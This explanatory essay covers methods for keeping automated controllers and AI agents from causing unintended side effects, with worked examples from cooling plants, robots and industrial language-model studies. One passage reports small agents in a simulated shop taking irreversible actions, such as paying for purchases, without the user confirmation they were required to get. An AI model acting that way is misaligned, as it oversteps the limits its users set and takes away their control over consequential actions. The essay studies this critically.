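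A cooling plant would be a reasonable place for a first trial because the old controller supplies a baseline and can take over if the new one stalls. Researchers could run two versions of an energy optimizer on alternate days, one with the penalty and one without. They would have to record things neither version can read, such as room humidity and tenant complaints, because improvements in those would be evidence that the penalty protects concerns nobody wrote down.

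## Learning unstated concerns from people, records and language models

An impact penalty discourages every kind of change because the controller has no information about which changes people mind. Other methods try to learn this from people's reactions, records of operators' past actions, or the general knowledge in a language model. These methods suit the way people notice problems. The managers of the two chiller plants, for example, could recognize a bad situation far more easily than write a rule against it.

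### Learning from objections

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe a robot that pushes a box across a room as quickly as possible and dirties a rug on the way, because its software has no information about rugs. Their method collects judgements of particular actions in particular situations, then fits a statistical model to predict penalties for situations nobody has judged. The robot then replans its route to account for both the task and the learned penalty.

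The task takes priority over the penalty, but a person sets a slack, which is the amount of task performance the robot may give up to avoid side effects. Without slack, the penalty could only break ties between plans that do the task equally well. The software can calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects by planning once as normal and once with every harmful action forbidden. If the box takes 20 moves across the rug and 23 around it, the slack is 3. If the rug covers the whole floor, no slack is large enough and a person has to choose a value.

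Nobody has to decide how many seconds a clean rug is worth, the kind of trade-off the chiller plants' managers could not quantify. But the robot will use all its slack even for a tiny benefit, so it would make all three extra moves to keep one more corner of the rug clean.

The judgements can take several forms.

| Feedback | What the person does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | Puts a number on a randomly chosen action | Few people can give such numbers |
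| Approval | Accepts or rejects a randomly chosen action | Single actions are hard to judge out of context, and a rejection does not show how bad the harm is |
| Correction | Watches the robot, stops it and names a better action | Somebody has to watch all the time |
| Demonstration | Does the task a few times | The robot learns nothing about situations the person never entered |
| Exploration | Nothing, because the robot tries actions in a simulator | The designer must already have put the penalties into the simulator |

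Saisubramanian and colleagues compared these kinds of feedback on simulated 15-by-15 grids, one with the box and one with a car that splashes pedestrians when it drives fast through puddles. Corrections needed the fewest samples. Exact penalties and strict approvals greatly reduced the side effects after 500 questions. More demonstrations did not always help, partly because the software treats every action that differs from the demonstration as harmful, although a situation may have several acceptable actions.

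The researchers then removed the floor surface from the robot's description of its situation, leaving only whether it was pushing the box, and the robot learned much less. A robot that cannot distinguish the surfaces learns the average penalty across them. If the rug covers a fifth of the floor and each push across it deserves a penalty of 10, the robot learns a penalty of 2 for every push. The 20-move route across the rug then gets a total penalty of 40 and the 23-move route around it gets 46, so the learned penalty favours crossing the rug. Similarly, in a cooling plant without a humidity sensor, an operator who objects to 10 °C water only on humid days would teach the controller a small penalty for 10 °C water in all weather.

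When a controller lacks the sensors to learn about a concern, a person may be able to change its surroundings instead. Saisubramanian and colleagues propose that the robot provide sample routes and a person make small alterations, such as removing the rug, whenever the harm prevented outweighs the burden of the alteration. The robot plans again after each alteration, and any that stops the robot from finishing its task is reversed. In the laboratory with the undersized cooling coil, someone could fit a larger one, which could let the optimizer run warmer water without any information about the laboratory.

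### Harm that builds up

Some harms depend on what happened before. A tenant may forgive one stuffy afternoon but not ten in a row, and a penalty on single actions cannot always represent that. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues instead learn from complete runs, each labelled with the worst side effect in it.

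They learn a finite state controller, a small machine that moves between a handful of internal states as events happen, so that its current state summarizes the past. Despite its name, it only tracks events. For chiller starts, the states could be "none today", "one", "two" and "too many", with a penalty only for the last. The training software alternates between estimating which states the machine passed through in each run and adjusting its transitions to make the recorded labels more likely. The planner then tracks the machine's state along with the robot's own and searches for the best plan that stays within both the slack and a limit on how often each kind of side effect may occur.

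In the driving test, splashing along more than a quarter of the route counted as mild harm, and splashing near pedestrians counted as severe harm. A seven-state machine learned from 300 labelled runs classified 89% of 1,155 new runs correctly. With a slack of 15%, the resulting plan caused no harm of either kind in 10,000 simulated trips. The box robot needed a slack of 20% because no acceptable plan existed at 15%.

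The earlier method failed almost every time in these tests, even with a perfect model of the harm. It divides the slack among decisions, allowing each one (1 − γ) times the total, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and a total slack of 5, each decision may lose only 0.05. Wrapping the box in a protective sheet loses 5 in one decision, so the method never allows it, even though the loss is within the total slack. Many protective steps in a plant, such as starting a second chiller early, also take their whole loss at once. The earlier paper had reported good results on similar grids, so the size of the failure may depend on the settings.

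Srivastava and colleagues' method still requires a designer to supply the events, such as "driving fast" and "pedestrian nearby". They leave noisy labels and incomplete observations to future work, and both are common in buildings. Occupants may complain a day after the problem occurs, and most never complain.

### What records and surroundings imply

Operators' past decisions are also evidence of what concerns them, and most plants already record these decisions. Inverse constraint learning assumes that the operator was pursuing a known objective, such as low electricity use, and searches for limits that would explain why the operator passed up options that served that objective better.

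Suppose an operator sets the chilled water to a whole number of degrees from 5 to 12 °C each day. Warmer water saves power, so assume that an operator with no limit would be twice as likely to choose each setting as the one a degree colder. The eight settings then have relative weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, which add up to 255. The weights of the four settings up to 8 °C add up to 15, so an operator with no limit would choose one of those four on about 6% of days. An operator with an upper limit of 8 °C would do so every day. Each day at or below 8 °C therefore multiplies the odds that the operator has this limit, rather than none, by 17, and three such days multiply them by almost 5,000.

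This arithmetic counts every day as a fresh decision. If the water has stayed at 7 °C since the plant opened, hundreds of days may reflect a single choice, perhaps made by the installer. Luo and colleagues' plants had this kind of record, and an optimizer that inferred limits from it would reproduce the old controller's behavior and save little energy.

The record looks the same whether the operator kept the water cold to prevent damp rooms or to comply with a warranty that expired years ago. If the operator once let the water reach 10 °C during a breakdown, a method that tolerates no violations can't infer an 8 °C limit. Overrides are probably the most informative entries, since the operator made them deliberately and often used more electricity as a result.

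Software can also learn from the designer's written objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that software should treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. "Minimize travel time", written for dry roads, reveals little about what the designer would want on flooded ones. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that inferring the designer's wishes this way does not scale to large, complex settings, and that changing the reward of a system in use requires extensive testing for new risks.

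Software can also infer some of people's preferences from their surroundings before it acts. A method published by Shah and colleagues in 2019 assumes that people have already shaped those surroundings to suit themselves, and works out which preferences would have made the present state a likely result of what they did earlier.

Suppose an owner has walked past a vase in a narrow corridor 50 times. If a careless owner has a 10% chance of breaking it on each pass, it had a 0.5% chance of surviving. If a careful owner has a 1% chance, it had a 61% chance. An intact vase is therefore more than 100 times as likely if the owner cares about it. The same reasoning applies to a plant room's records. If two chillers have run for 20,100 and 20,300 hours although one is clearly more efficient, somebody has probably been sharing out the wear, because an operator who cared only about the electricity bill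 would have favoured the efficient one. Luo and colleagues had to add protection against uneven wear by hand.

This method can distinguish the features people have maintained from those they have ignored, unlike an impact penalty that compares everything with the starting state. It goes wrong where the state reflects neglect or a software default. A filter may be clogged because nobody has looked at it, and the chillers may have similar running hours because the software came with a rotation rule, even if nobody cares whether they do. The method also needs a realistic model of what would have happened otherwise, and it can use only the parts of the state that the software can read.

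### What a question costs

A controller could ask before doing something doubtful. Saisubramanian and colleagues summarize a method for this that Zhang, Durfee and Singh developed in 2018. The software lists the features of its surroundings that it may not be allowed to change and looks for a plan that leaves them all alone. If it finds one, it uses that plan without asking. Otherwise it asks about a few features, choosing the questions that most reduce how much worse its plan could be than the best one. In a 2020 extension, the software stops if it finds that every plan has side effects. Stopping is reasonable for a cleaning robot but not for a plant that cools a clinic. Because the software asks only when it can't find a plan that leaves every listed feature alone, it could also choose a very expensive plan when the operator would gladly have approved a cheap one.

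Whether a controller should ask an operator before acting depends on the stakes and on how unsure the controller is. Suppose a change would save $50 but has a 5% chance of doing $500 of damage. Going ahead is worth 50 − 0.05 × 500 = $25 on average. Asking first, and going ahead only with permission, is worth 0.95 × 50 = $47.50 before the cost of the question, so asking is worth up to $22.50. If the chance of damage is 0.5%, asking is worth only up to $2.25. If five minutes of an operator's time costs $4, asking is worthwhile only in the first case.

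The 5% is the weak point, because a controller with no information about the laboratory upstairs assigns no probability to ruining its samples and so never asks. Questions help with concerns the controller already has some reason to suspect.

Questions to operators also add up. Luo and colleagues' agent chose settings 288 times a day, so an operator would get about six questions a day if 2% of its choices raised one, and 58 if 20% did. Operators who face that many may approve the choices without thinking. Teaching takes time as well. At a minute each, the 500 judgements in the grid tests would take a person more than eight hours, and the largest number tested, 7,000, would take nearly three weeks of full-time work. But the features that mattered on those grids came in no more than eight combinations, so far fewer judgements might have been needed if the questions had been well chosen rather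 than random.

### General knowledge from language models

Language models could help identify some of the consequences that controllers miss, because their training text describes much of what people object to. Current models don't need explicit instructions that offices should not be clammy or that laboratory samples can spoil. Using that knowledge in a plant is harder, and recent studies have tried it at different points in the control process.

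Zong, Jia and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes*, use a language model only before a reinforcement-learning controller begins training. The model reads equipment descriptions and operating procedures and turns them into cards. Each card names an action, a reading it affects, the direction of the effect and the delay. One might record that raising the chilled water setpoint raises indoor humidity within half an hour. During operation, a small numerical program compares each card with recent events and gives it a strength g between 0 and 2, where 1 means no recent evidence either way. The controller then judges an action of size a by way of

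tanh(g × a)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For an action of size 0.5, the result is 0.46 at the neutral strength, 0.60 if recent evidence has raised g to 1.4, and 0.20 if it has lowered g to 0.4. The same move therefore counts for more when the plant has been responding strongly.

The paper gives no experimental results, but it proposes shuffling the cards to see whether learning gets worse. If it doesn't, the cards contribute nothing. Two features of the design also limit what it could do about omitted variables. The reward stays as the designers wrote it, so the cards may help the controller predict humidity, but it still isn't rewarded for controlling humidity. And a check discards any card that mentions a reading the plant does not have, so without a humidity sensor, the warning about damp is removed before training starts, even if the manual states it explicitly.

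In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) had language models plan recoveries from faults in two simulated process units, one that mixes liquids from several tanks and a chemical reactor with cooling. When a fault occurs, one model chooses which operating state to aim for and another chooses the pump, valve or setpoint changes. Both models get an extract from a database of how the plant's parts are connected. A simulator runs the plan, and ordinary software checks it against the safety limits and returns any failure for another attempt. If the attempts run out, a fixed safety routine takes over, which counts as a failure for the language models.

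| Unit and fault | Successes in 10, GPT-4.1-mini | Successes in 10, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixer, pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixer, weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixer, blockage | 10 | 10 |
| Mixer, sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Mixer, leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor, fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor, weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini are small models, well behind the strongest of late 2026, so GPT-4.1-mini's 78 successes in 80 are encouraging. GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the plan needed, but with the weakened pump, 71 of its 184 activations switched on equipment that should have stayed off. Average recovery times ranged from 31 to 54 seconds, which is fast enough for a tank but much too slow for an overvoltage relay.

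In the fouled reactor, the language model made the kind of tradeoff an operator would make. As deposits built up, the cooling valve reached its limit and the reactor overheated. The model then reduced the flow of ingredients, which cut the heat but also lowered production.

But the models did not have to diagnose the fault, because the researchers assumed that a separate monitoring system had already identified and located it. The simulator could test plans only against faults programmed into it. Vyas and colleagues say that repeated attempts cannot make up for a missing diagnosis.

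Language models also act through software tools, and operators often care about what a command will change. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes a simulated office in which every tool is labelled by its effect. A tool can compute something, read data, make a change that someone can correct later, or do something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because people will have read it. The agent must get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action, and a program checks each run by replaying it. The researchers trained small models on examples of correct behaviour, then tested them in an online shop with tools that were not in the training examples.

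| Measure, for a model with 4 billion parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks solved | 53% | 99% |
| Shopping tasks solved | 74% | 83% |
| Irreversible shopping actions without confirmation, in 547 tasks | 7 | 24 |

In the office, the original model took 94 unconfirmed irreversible actions in 498 tasks, and training nearly eliminated them. In the shop, training more than tripled the number of such actions, and a different mix of training data produced 37. When asked to buy something, the trained models paid without confirming first in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks. Three other small models showed the same pattern, with unconfirmed actions rising from 1 to 45, 2 to 6 and 2 to 39.

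The models seem to have learned to confirm when they used particular tools, rather than whenever an action was irreversible. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote the effect labels into the tool descriptions and varied the tools' names in training, but this lowered the count only from 24 to 19, a difference that could be chance. The untrained model's general caution worked better with unfamiliar tools. Training on outcomes alone can teach agents to break rules, but the training examples here all followed the rules and still weakened the models' caution elsewhere. An engineer who trains a model on one plant's procedures should therefore test it on equipment not covered in training.

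### A drifting sensor in a timber kiln

The recovery study gave its models a diagnosis, but the Swedish research institute RISE has tested AI agents without one, on a simulated sawmill. The agents had to monitor a timber-drying kiln and diagnose faults, and they could request actions within fixed limits. When a humidity sensor gradually began to give wrong values, none of the models identified the fault, the timber was damaged and no alarm went off, according to the Swedish electronics news site etn.se. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told the site that how good an agent is depends on what its tools let it see, and how dangerous it is depends on what they let it do.

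The article does not name the models or give the number of runs, so the result is weak evidence about how often the best current models would miss such a drift. It also leaves out which other readings the agents had, and that matters most for interpreting the failure. Any capable language model contains the fact that humidity sensors drift and that timber cracks if it dries too fast. Whether this knowledge is any use depends on the evidence, as Bayes' rule shows:

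odds of drift after the readings = odds before × P(readings | drift) / P(readings | no drift)

General knowledge helps the model set the prior odds of drift and estimate how probable the readings are with and without it. If the readings are equally probable either way, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the odds stay the same however much the model has read about kilns.

Drift in one sensor often changes some other reading. If the kiln's humidity loop uses the drifting sensor, it corrects for the false reading and moves the vents or steam valves to unusual positions. Suppose the vent opening at this stage is normally distributed around 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the vents are 50% open, which is what a certain amount of drift would cause. That observation is about 7.4 times as likely with the drift as without it. If the odds of drift were 1 to 100 beforehand,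 they are now about 7 to 100. Two more independent signs of the same strength, such as the weight of a sample board and the fan power, would raise the probability of drift to about 80%. A model that knows how kilns work could make these comparisons without a written rule for them, if it receives the other readings.

A language model can recommend taking a new reading even when the existing readings haven't changed. Suppose a sensor has a 2% chance of drifting in any week, drift ruins a $10,000 batch, and a manual check costs $50. The expected weekly loss without checks is $200, so a weekly check pays for itself. A language model could recommend the check before the first batch goes in, though a maintenance schedule could also include it. The controller then needs a way to request the check and a person to carry it out.

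Broad knowledge therefore solves the part of the problem that comes from not knowing what people mind, but a controller still needs to measure the facts its decision depends on. GPT-4.1-mini recovered from a sensor fault in all ten runs when the system had already identified the fault, whereas no model in the kiln trial detected a sensor fault. The models and plants differed, but the results suggest that detecting a fault is harder for these models than choosing a remedy.

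RISE is working on a partial answer that attaches descriptions to industrial data, recording what a sensor measures, where it sits, its unit and which values are reasonable. A reading of 50 °C is normal in a timber kiln but may be a serious fault in a cooling system. Such descriptions would have revealed the confusion of Fahrenheit and Celsius in Luo and colleagues' limits, but would not reveal a slow drift within the reasonable range unless they also recorded how the readings should move together. The work is part of a project with 11.8 million kronor of public funding that runs until April 2029, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*.

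Human operators might have missed the drift too, as the pipeline operators in Edmonton missed the burst, but a kiln operator can open the door and look at the boards. A more informative version of the RISE trial would give experienced operators and the models the same screens, then add a second humidity sensor, and then let both request an inspection. If the models failed only with the original screens, the remedy would be more sensors and better access to people, but if they still failed with the second sensor, the problem would be in the models themselves.
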